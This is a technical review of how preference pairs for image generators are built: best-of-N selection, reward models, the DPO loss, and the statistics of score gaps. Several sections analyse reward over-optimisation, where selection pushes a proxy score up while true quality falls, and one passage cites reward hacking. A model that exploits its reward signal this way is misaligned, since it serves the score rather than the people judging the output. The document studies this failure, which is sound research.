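# Best-of-N selection, dataset size and reward over-optimisation in preference data for image generators

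## How preference data for image generators are made and used

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its first and longest stage of training uses captioned images, and the Qwen team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using billions of them. The network learns from these what pictures with a given caption look like, but not which of two plausible pictures people would prefer. Developers therefore often add a later stage that uses preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred.

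*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The moon is over the cow" as an example. A developer might generate 16 images from this prompt, each with a different random seed. Most might show the moon above the cow, while a few show the cow above the moon or a cow with five legs. A reward model then gives each image a score meant to predict human preference, based on the image and the prompt. The developer keeps the highest-scoring image as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred, and discards the other 14. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the preferred image more likely relative to the dispreferred one. The developer repeats this process for thousands of prompts.

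The number of candidate images generated per prompt is called N. Best-of-N selection keeps the candidate with the highest score, while best-versus-worst pairing matches the highest scorer with the lowest. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 seeds per prompt to tune two models for inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture. The labels came from public reward models, and nobody labelled the training images by hand.

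### From noise to candidates

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to undo noise. In flow matching, each training step takes a real image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image x₀, and at t = 1 it is pure noise ε. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity ε − x₀, the direction the mixture moves as t grows. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, write this as a differential equation that the sampler solves backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Diffusion models mix image and noise on a different schedule, and their network usually predicts the noise.

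The random seed fixes the starting noise. The standard flow-matching sampler adds no further randomness, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture, while a new seed gives a different one. Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, but the seed fixes that too. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Human Preference Score v2* that the pictures differ in quality as well as in content. This variation in quality makes it useful to choose among candidates.

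### What scores the candidates

The oldest reward models still in wide use build on CLIP, a pair of text and image encoders whose output vectors point in similar directions when a caption and an image match. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to create PickScore, which multiplies the inner product of the prompt and image vectors by a learned constant. During training, they used the scores of two images, s₁ and s₂, to calculate the probability that a user would prefer the first, exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and fitted it to real users' choices.

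On choices held back from training, PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The measure gives half a point when either the prediction or the user's label is a tie, but not both. The experts were the authors' friends and colleagues and did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt, which qualifies the authors' description of PickScore as "superhuman". Its accuracy is also only modestly above chance, so a reward model of this kind provides weak evidence about any single pair of images.

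HPSv2, the scorer of Wu and colleagues, has the same CLIP design but different training data. Paid annotators made 798,090 choices among 433,760 images, which came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. *ImageReward* (2023) describes a scorer that starts from BLIP, another pretrained image-and-text network, and adds a small network that turns BLIP's features into one number. The scorer's training set contains 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts.

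VQAScore, introduced by Lin and colleagues, needs no preference labels. It turns the prompt into a question, here "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?", gives the question and the image to a model that answers questions about pictures, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Lin and colleagues argued that CLIP's text encoder treats a prompt much like a bag of words, and so confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. VQAScore measures only how well the image matches the prompt, so a drab picture with the moon over the cow should outscore a beautiful one with the moon under it.

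Newer scorers replace CLIP or BLIP with a large vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built theirs on Qwen2-VL and 1.17 million comparisons. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for a portion that came from Midjourney users' choices. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread instead of one number, so the training loss can allow for annotators' disagreement and mistakes. UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), can either score one image or pick the better of two.

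Reward models can be trained on human ratings of single images as well as on choices between two images. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on pairwise choices and another on ratings from 1 to 5, then tuned a generator with each. They report finer texture and fewer artefacts with the model trained on ratings, which they attribute to ratings recording how good an image is rather than only which of two is better. However, their evidence is a set of sample pictures, and the two groups of annotators worked from different instructions, so the label format may not fully explain the difference.

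### The training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *SePPO*, set out the goal behind it: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and a reference model, usually the original. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved. DPO pursues that goal by ordinary supervised training on pairs. For an image generator, the loss on one pair is

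loss = −log σ(−β[(L_w − Lref_w) − (L_l − Lref_l)])

L_w is the denoising error on the preferred image ("w" for winner) for the generator being trained. It is the squared error in the network's prediction of the noise or the velocity after noise is added to the image. L_l is the same error on the dispreferred image ("l" for loser). Lref_w and Lref_l are the errors of the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator, on the same two images. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. Training averages this loss over many pairs and noise levels.

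Denoising errors appear here because calculating the exact probability that a diffusion model will produce a given image takes a lot of computation. The error can be used instead because, roughly, the lower it is on an image, the more likely the generator is to produce that image. The first round bracket is therefore negative when training has made the preferred image more likely than it was under the reference model, and the second is positive when training has made the dispreferred image less likely.

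The loss depends only on the difference between the two brackets. The illustrative figures below assume β = 2000, the value Shen and colleagues used, and a reference error of 0.1000 on both images.

| State of the generator | L_w | L_l | Difference of brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on the preferred image, worse on the dispreferred | 0.0995 | 0.1005 | −0.001 | 0.127 |
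| Worse on both | 0.1010 | 0.1020 | −0.001 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the generator has become less likely to produce either image, yet the loss is as low as in the row above because the likelihood of the dispreferred image fell further. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as lowering the error on preferred images while raising it on the others, but the formula does not require the error on preferred images to fall. The loss can therefore fall while the generator moves away from bad images without moving towards good ones, and it does not determine what the generator produces instead.

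The constant β controls how far the generator may drift from the reference model. With a large β, a tiny gap between the errors brings the loss close to zero, after which the pair has almost no further effect and the generator stays near the reference model. With a small β, the same pair continues to affect the generator for longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the permitted distance is roughly proportional to 1/β. β is usually much larger for image generators than for text models. Wang and colleagues, for example, set it to 5000 for image generators and 0.1 for models that answer in words. These values are not directly comparable, because the first multiplies very small differences in squared error and the second multiplies differences in log probability.

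Zhang and colleagues also write out the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update. It shrinks when the two images are similar, because their contributions nearly cancel. Such pairs change the generator little, which is one reason to pair candidates from opposite ends of the ranking.

### Human labels and machine labels

Pick-a-Pic is the best-known public collection of human-labelled pairs. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application in which a user writes a prompt, sees two generated images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. The training set of the second release has 959,040 pairs, according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). Removing the ties leaves 851,293 usable pairs over 58,960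 prompts, figures that both *ToPO* (2026) and *FestDPO* (2026) report.

That is about 14 pairs per prompt, but the pairs are not fully independent, because the winner of one round stays on screen for the next. Some prompts also appear far more often than others. Wu and colleagues found that, in the smaller first release, prompts repeated more than 50 times made up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but supplied 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues therefore gave frequent prompts less weight when they trained PickScore.

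Pick-a-Pic also becomes outdated as generators improve. Its images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, so a developer who tunes a newer generator on them is training it to avoid the faults of older ones. With a reward model, the developer can instead label new images from the generator being tuned, as many as the available compute allows.

Wang and colleagues compared human and machine preference labels on the generator SDXL-Turbo. They took prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated ten candidate images for each, and used UnifiedReward to choose 14,000 pairs. DPO on the original Pick-a-Pic data raised the average ImageReward score from 0.82 to 0.93, and DPO on the new pairs raised it to 1.05. PickScore and HPSv2 ranked the models in the same order. These results are encouraging for machine labels, but the two datasets differed in their images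 as well as their labels, and the evaluation used automatic scorers and no human judges.

Developers of large generators still use human annotators. For Qwen-Image, the Qwen team generates several images per prompt from different seeds and asks annotators to select the best and the worst, or to report that none is good enough. This is best-versus-worst pairing with people, rather than a reward model, judging the images. When a prompt comes with a reference image, annotators compare the outputs with it and, if the difference is large, mark the worst output as rejected. The reference image can serve as the preferred image in the pair.

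The Meituan LongCat team's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant of best-versus-worst pairing. The team generates six candidates per prompt, and annotators score each from 1 to 5. The team discards images scored 3, then pairs those scored 4 or 5 with those scored 1 or 2. A prompt whose six candidates all turn out well yields no pairs. This leaves less data, but it avoids a problem with plain best-versus-worst pairing, which must pick a "worst" image for such prompts even though that image may be perfectly good.

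Other recipes give some or all of the labelling work to vision-language models. *Z-Image* (2025) describes hand-labelling subjective qualities such as style as slow and dependent on experts, and restricts its DPO stage to traits with a right answer, such as correct spelling in the picture or the correct number of objects. Vision-language models propose the pairs and people check them. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (July 2026) leaves the labelling entirely to a vision-language model, which scores five candidate images per prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring images form the pair, and the recipe penalises pairs whose images look nearly identical.

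Some developers now use reinforcement learning after training on pairs, or instead of it. Xu and colleagues generate a group of images for each prompt during training, score them all, and subtract the group's mean from each score. Training then makes images that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. This method uses every image, whereas the 14 middling cow images in the earlier example went unused. However, the reward model guides training continuously, so any bias in it matters at least as much as it does with pairs.

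### Two quantities to keep apart

Preference data can be scaled in two ways. Candidate scaling raises N, the number of candidates per prompt from which each pair is chosen. Sample scaling raises the number of preference pairs that the generator trains on. With one pair per prompt, 10,000 pairs require 20,000 images at N = 2 and 160,000 at N = 16. The training set is the same size in both cases, but the pairs at N = 16 usually have a larger score gap because each consists of the best and worst of 16 candidates instead of two random draws.

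One pool of candidates can also supply many pairs. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) reports 500 images per prompt and 67,500 training pairs for two of its tasks. Five hundred images allow 124,750 pairs for a single prompt, so the number of pairs there is a sampling choice and a poor guide to how many prompts the generator has seen. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) instead turns the pairs in Pick-a-Pic back into sets of candidates by gathering all the images that share a prompt into one list and scoring them offline.

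When a reward model selects the images, its score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward. The true reward is the quality that people would find in the images. Reward over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

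## What drawing more candidates does to a pair

The score gap within a best-versus-worst pair tends to widen as N grows. Order statistics, the study of ranked values in a sample, such as the largest and smallest, shows by how much. The calculation needs an assumption about how scores vary and, if the reward model is imperfect, one number for how closely scores track quality.

### The gap in scores

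Suppose that the scores of one prompt's candidates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each score in standard deviations from that prompt's average, and let a_N be the expected score of the best of N. For the best score to equal x, one of the N candidates must score x and the other N − 1 must score less. This gives

a_N = N · ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single score falls below x. The integral has no simple general solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates numerical values up to N = 200. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the worst candidate lies a_N below the average, so the expected gap between best and worst is 2a_N. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) uses the same integral, doubled, and puts the gap for ten draws at 3.08.

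| Candidates N | Best score a_N | Best-worst gap 2a_N | Added to the gap by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | – |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 4.14 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 4.69 | 0.55 |

Each doubling of N doubles the number of images to generate and adds less to the gap than the doubling before. For very large N, a_N approaches √(2 ln N). This formula is too high at the values of N developers use, giving 2.35 instead of 1.77 at N = 16, but it shows why the growth is so slow.

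Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit of drawing more candidates to greater diversity among them, which widens the quality gap between the best and the worst. The generator itself is equally diverse at N = 2 and N = 16, but more draws from the same distribution tend to reach further into both tails.

The normal assumption affects the size of the gap but not its direction. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the result that, for any continuous distribution of scores, the best of N ranks on average above a fraction N/(N + 1) of everything the generator could produce. Ties can only lower that figure. The fraction is 67% at N = 2, 94% at N = 16 and 98% at N = 64, so the best candidate's rank can improve little after 16 draws. Whether the last few percentiles justify more draws depends on how much scores differ within them. VQAScore, for example, is a probability and cannot exceed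 1. On an easy prompt, many candidates may score just below 1, and further draws then widen the gap mainly by finding worse images.

### Adding an imperfect reward model

A wide gap in scores is useful only if it reflects a gap in quality. Let r be the correlation between score and true quality among the candidates for one prompt, with both measured in standard deviations. If the two are jointly normal, a candidate with score s has true quality

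q = r·s + √(1 − r²)·z

Here z is a standard normal variable, independent of the score, that stands for everything about quality the reward model misses. Choosing candidates by score reveals nothing about z, so z averages zero in the best-scoring image and in the worst-scoring one. The first term alone survives the averaging:

expected true gap = 2·r·a_N

With a mediocre reward model (r = 0.5), the expected true gap in quality grows from 0.56 standard deviations at N = 2 to 1.77 at N = 16.

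The same model gives the chance that the pair is in the right order, meaning that the preferred image really is the better one. For two random candidates the exact answer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two thirds, or 67%, when r = 0.5. For N = 16 the calculation runs as follows:

1. The average score gap is 2 × 1.77 = 3.53.
2. The average true gap is 0.5 × 3.53 = 1.77.
3. The missed part of quality differs between the two images by a random amount with standard deviation √(2(1 − r²)) = √1.5 = 1.22.
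4. The average true gap is therefore 1.77 / 1.22 = 1.44 standard deviations above zero, and Φ(1.44) is about 0.925.

About 92% of the pairs are in the right order. Assuming that every prompt has the average gap gives 92.5%. Accounting for variation in the gap lowers this to just under 92%, because prompts with small gaps lose more correct labels than prompts with large gaps add.

Drawing more candidates thus makes the labels more reliable, even with a mediocre scorer, because the two images differ more and are easier to rank. An accuracy of 67% on random pairs is close to PickScore's accuracy on human choices, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because PickScore's test includes ties and many of its pairs mix images from different generators.

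The gains from drawing more candidates shrink gradually. At N = 64, about 97% of pairs are correctly ordered, five points more than at N = 16, but this takes four times as many images. A better scorer can give the same benefit with fewer images. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 at N = 16 widens the expected true gap as much as raising N to 36 with the old scorer.

A correctly ordered pair can still have a mediocre winner. With r = 0.5 and N = 16, the winner is on average only 0.88 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and for roughly one prompt in six it is worse. A mediocre scorer therefore helps less when best-of-N selection keeps only the winner, for instance to train on it directly, than in best-versus-worst pairing, because the pair also benefits from how bad the loser is.

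The closest test of how well normal draws describe selection by a real reward model comes from language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled possible answers as independent normal draws that a developer knows only through M pairwise comparisons. The model predicts that the best achievable gain in true reward grows like √(log M). They then trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a much larger "gold" model, and used them to choose among as many as 8,192 answers for each of 128 prompts. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain from best-of-N. For their smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

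### Why quality never falls in this model

The expected true gap, 2·r·a_N, rises with N whenever r is positive. No number of candidates is too many, apart from the cost.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same property from a different starting point. They took a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normal. For every extra point of proxy reward, the expected true reward then rises by

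Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

At r = 0.5, a quarter of any advantage in score is real quality and the rest is luck, so a higher score should still bring some real improvement. Yet in their experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall. They concluded that the noise must have a different shape or that some other process must be at work. A similar decline appeared in image models when Shen and colleagues built pairs with HPSv2, as GPT-4's ratings of the tuned models worsened late in scaling.

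One possible missing ingredient is heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into a research paper, explains why the tail matters. If quality and error are both normally distributed, each further step from the average is disproportionately unlikely, so a very high score most likely combines fairly good quality with a fairly large error in the image's favour. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score more likely comes from one enormous error, so the top candidate is usually an ordinary image whose score is far too high.

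*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in the reward is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, ever harder selection eventually yields no more true quality than random choice. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the gains continue indefinitely. One language reward model's scores for text from a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error is independent of quality in practice.

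Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show exactly which part of the score range decides the outcome. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes images that outscore 99% of the generator's output. The expected true quality of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows, so V(N) can decline only if Q(u) declines somewhere. At N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores therefore has very little effect on V(N) at N = 4 but a decisive one at N = 200. This is why a reward model can do well on ordinary accuracy tests, which average over all kinds of pairs, and still give poor selections at large N.

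Gui and colleagues simulated several kinds of error with up to 512 candidates. With normal errors, results improved steadily as the number of candidates grew. With Laplace errors, whose tails fade more slowly, they reached a plateau. With strongly heavy-tailed errors, they peaked and then declined at all six correlations tested. The decline was later and milder at higher correlations.

Errors without heavy tails can also lower the winner's quality if their size depends on the quality of the picture. Gui and colleagues prove that when such errors are normally distributed, the winner's expected quality moves towards the quality level with the largest errors as N grows. For example, a scorer may be consistent on good pictures and erratic on broken ones. Most broken pictures then get low scores, but with enough candidates, one will get a high enough score by mistake to win. In the largest decline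 they simulated with such errors, best-of-N ended up worse than choosing at random. Quality also declined at large N in a case where the scorer ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were uncommon in real language-model data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, each with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. With one reward model, correctness peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as N exceeded 1. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the tail measure did, so checking only accuracy is less risky than the theory alone suggests. These data don't show how often image scorers fail in the same way.

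A second possible factor is that the correlation between a feature and quality weakens among extreme images. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because they were better in its training data, and continues to do so even when extra length no longer improves them. Fine detail could work the same way in images, improving them until they become cluttered.

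The third is the training itself. Selection can only pick from what the generator already produces, and the KL divergence of the selected images from the generator's original output grows about as slowly as log N. Training on the selected pairs changes the generator, which can then produce images that were extremely rare among the original candidates, and the reward model may be much less reliable on those images. Quality can therefore fall after training at large N even if the pairs were ordered correctly.

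### How a steady bias enters the pairs

So far the errors have been random, with no pattern that the generator could learn. A reward model may also have a consistent bias, for example towards bright pictures. Selecting on the total score then selects on brightness as well. If the correlation between score and brightness among the candidates is r_b, the preferred image is on average 2·r_b·a_N standard deviations brighter than the dispreferred one, by the same reasoning as for quality.

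As a small example, let

score = quality + 0.5 × brightness + random error

with all three parts independent and each with a standard deviation of 1. People are indifferent to brightness. The score's variance is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. Its correlation with quality is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and its correlation with brightness is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33.

| | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
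| Expected quality gap | 0.75 | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Expected brightness gap | 0.38 | 1.18 | 1.56 |
| Pairs whose preferred image is better | 73% | 98% | over 99% |
| Pairs whose preferred image is brighter | 61% | 81% | 88% |

The brightness gap is half the quality gap at every N, so drawing more candidates doesn't increase the bias's share of the selection, but it does make the bias much more consistent across pairs. At N = 2 the preferred image is the darker one in 39% of pairs, so a generator trained on them gets mixed evidence about brightness. At N = 16 the preferred image is the brighter one in four pairs out of five. Going from 16 to 64 candidates can hardly improve the ordering by quality, which is already almost perfect, but it makes the pairs favour brighter images even more consistently.

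Even with this bias, the expected true gap never first grows and then shrinks as N rises. If people mildly dislike brightness, so that true quality drops by a constant c for each standard deviation of brightness, the gap becomes 2·a_N·(1 − 0.5c)/1.5. When c is below 2, more candidates always help. When c is above 2, the chosen image is worse than the rejected one on average, even at N = 2, and more candidates make the pairs worse.

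A turning point requires a preference that reverses, such as when people like slightly brighter images but dislike glare. In the example, the preferred images at N = 16 are only 0.59 standard deviations brighter than the average candidate, well within the generator's normal range, so few of them would have glare. But the pairs still train the generator towards brighter images, and the DPO loss has no term for when an image is bright enough. Only β, the length of training and the competing effects of other features limit how bright the generator's images become.

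### What limits N in practice

The table gives a_N in standard deviations, so it doesn't show how large a standard deviation is. If every seed gives nearly the same picture, the best and worst of 64 will also be nearly the same. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that current generators often produce homogeneous images. It uses human judgements to measure, for example, whether a request for an apple yields apples of different colours. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) traces part of the problem in flow-based generators to the first denoising steps, when the overall layout forms and different seeds already follow much the same path.

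A preference pair depends on variation in quality, which may also be shrinking. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) compares good and bad seeds across generations of models. Bad seeds produce obvious failures in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in Stable Diffusion 3.0 and Hunyuan DiT they produce pictures that look convincing at first glance. The comparison rests on illustrative examples, but it fits the general rise in image quality.

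Low variation in quality among the candidates shrinks the true gap and makes the scorer's errors relatively larger. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.73, the correlation r is 0.5. Halving the variation in quality, with the same errors, lowers the correlation to 0.28 and the expected true gap at N = 16 from 1.77 to 0.49. Restoring the old gap by drawing more candidates would take several billion per prompt. The loss is probably smaller in practice, since a scorer tends to make similar errors on similar images, but making the candidates more varied clearly helps more than adding to their number.

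Near-identical candidates also make N misleading. If 16 images are four pictures that each appear four times with trivial differences, the expected score gap is close to 2.06, the value for N = 4, rather than 3.53, the value for N = 16. *TPSO* (2025) describes such near-repeats as a common result of sampling one prompt many times. To build its preference set, *The urban right to AI* (2026) generated 20 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the seed, the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the sampler follows the prompt. It then kept the four images that were least alike as measured by CLIP. Varying the settings makes the candidates more varied, but an image may then win because of a better guidance scale, which a developer could have chosen for every image.

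Selection cannot fix some faults. *T-DIG* (2026) points out that a larger pool takes more compute and still contains only what the model already produces. If a generator never puts the moon above the cow, every picture in a pool of 64 will be wrong, and selection will pick the most attractive of them.

Scoring the candidates takes additional compute. A CLIP-based scorer needs one pass through a fairly small network per image, far less than the many denoising steps that made the image. A large vision-language model needs considerably more, and a developer who combines several scorers has to run each of them on every candidate. The ensemble that Shen and colleagues built ranks all 16 candidates under each reward model, so with nine reward models a single pair requires 144 scores.

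With a fixed budget, a larger N also means fewer pairs. At one pair per prompt, 160,000 images yield 80,000 pairs at N = 2, 10,000 at N = 16 and 2,500 at N = 64. With r = 0.5, about 67%, 92% and 97% of those pairs are in the right order. The compute needed for a training run depends on the number of pairs, not on how many candidates were drawn for each, so a developer who plans many runs on the same data can justify a larger N than one who plans a single run. Even so, moving from 16 candidates to 64 cuts the number of pairs by three quarters and widens the gap by only one third.

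## Which candidates to pair

Sixteen candidates form 120 possible pairs, and best-versus-worst pairing uses only one of them. That pair has the widest score gap and, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, is the most likely to be ranked correctly. But training on a different pair may improve the generator more, and a developer can change the selection rule without generating more images.

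The top-ranked candidate may be an image that the reward model overrates, which is more likely with a larger pool. The bottom-ranked candidate may be so bad that the generator learns little from it. Suppose that one of 64 images for "The moon is over the cow" is a smear of colour, and it is used as the rejected image. The pair is labelled correctly, but it trains the generator to avoid smears, which it hardly ever produces, rather than the much more common mistake of putting the cow above the moon. The generator can also lower the DPO loss on this pair just by making the smear even less likely.

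### Moving in from the extremes

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the two ends separately in language models, where the candidates are written responses. They used DPO to tune Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which they had already fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, and the ready-made chat models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The prompts came from the public UltraFeedback collection, and the reward model ArmoRM scored the responses. Each tuned model then answered the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares its answers with a reference model's. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

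Under the usual rule, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, more responses helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct at first and then hurt it.

| Responses per prompt | Untuned | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

Even at 400 responses the tuned model was far better than the original, so the extra sampling lost only part of the gain. None of the other three models improved steadily either. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, for example, improved slightly and then got worse.

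To find out which end was at fault, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven positions in each prompt's scores: the lowest, the highest, and the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Seven positions give 21 possible pairs, so with four models they trained 84 versions. In most cases the best pair combined a preferred response near μ + 2σ with a rejected one near μ − 2σ. They then repeated part of the grid for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt:

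| Preferred response | Rejected: lowest | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
| μ + 2σ | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |

The loss came mainly from using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Using a response at μ − 2σ instead gained 7 points when the preferred response was the highest-scoring one and 11 when it was near μ + 2σ. Replacing the highest-scoring response with one near μ + 2σ changed the results much less, so preferred responses with inflated scores weren't the main problem here.

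The advice to reject at μ − 2σ is more precise than these numbers justify. When the highest-scoring response was preferred, rejecting at any position from μ − 2σ up to the mean gave 48% or 49%, and each figure comes from a single training run. Avoiding the lowest-scoring responses while keeping a reasonable gap between the preferred and rejected responses seems to matter more than the exact position.

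Order statistics may explain why the decline began where it did. The lowest of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 60 averages 2.32. In best-versus-worst pairing, the rejected response therefore falls below μ − 2σ on average once there are more than about 27 responses. That number lies between the sample sizes that gave the best result in the first table and the first decline. Real scores are often skewed or clustered, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so the match may be partly coincidence.

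For practical use, they propose a simpler rule: pair the highest-scoring of all N responses, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring of five drawn at random, as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. Under a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but the flat stretch in the table suggests that this hardly matters. With this rule, all four models improved as N rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. With another reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off.

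The improvement was small for the compute it took. Pairing the highest-reward response of 400 with one whose reward was near μ − 2σ gave 49.1%, compared with a previously published 48.2% for DPO on the best and worst of five. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, the figures were 37.3% and 35.2%.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but worse models, which suggests that these pairs were easy to fit and that the models learned little from them that generalised. The researchers also argue mathematically that a large score gap saturates the loss. This argument is weaker because it substitutes the reward model's scores for the trained model's own log-probability ratios in the DPO formula.

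For images, the rule can make a difference only in fairly large pools. The lowest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so best-versus-worst pairing at N = 16 usually doesn't reach the harmful region. For the rule to help, the lowest-scoring images would also have to be bad in a rare and uninformative way. That is plausible for a generator that occasionally outputs garbage, but less so for a recent one that fails by producing convincing pictures with an object missing. The reward model must also be reliable for the highest-scoring images, since the rule keeps choosing the top scorer as N grows. Xiao and colleagues list the need for a strong reward model as a limitation.

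*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), also about language models, sets both a minimum and a maximum for the score gap. For a given criterion, the method measures the gap between the scores of responses that satisfy it and those that violate it, relative to the spread within each group. It discards cases where this ratio is too small, because noise may explain the gap, and cases where it is too large, because trivially easy comparisons, such as those with an answer in the wrong language, may encourage reward hacking.

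### Pairs with nothing to choose between them

The best and worst candidates can also be too similar. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 16,000 pairs made with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. The pairs follow an earlier method, SILMM, in which the model generates and labels its own training data by pairing the best candidate with the worst.

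Their test splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions. For the moon prompt, these might be "Does the picture show a cow?" and "Is the moon above the cow?" An image passes a question if the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". Oh and colleagues call a pair preference-ambiguous if both images pass exactly the same questions. A preference-false pair is an ambiguous pair in which both images pass every question or both fail every question. They found that ambiguous pairs were common in every category of prompt, from colours to spatial layout.

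Drawing more candidates removes some of these pairs. If a generator meets a prompt's single requirement 90% of the time, the chance that all candidates pass or all fail is 82% at N = 2 but only 19% at N = 16. With a 99% success rate, the chance at N = 16 is still 85%. Very easy and nearly impossible prompts therefore keep producing false pairs at any practical N. Human annotators can reject a set of failures, as in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, but an automatic recipe needs a filter.

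Ambiguity here concerns only how well the images match the prompt. Two images that both match it may still differ in beauty, and a reward model trained on overall preference may rank them correctly. Discarding such pairs makes sense for a developer who wants better prompt-following, but not necessarily for one who wants more attractive images.

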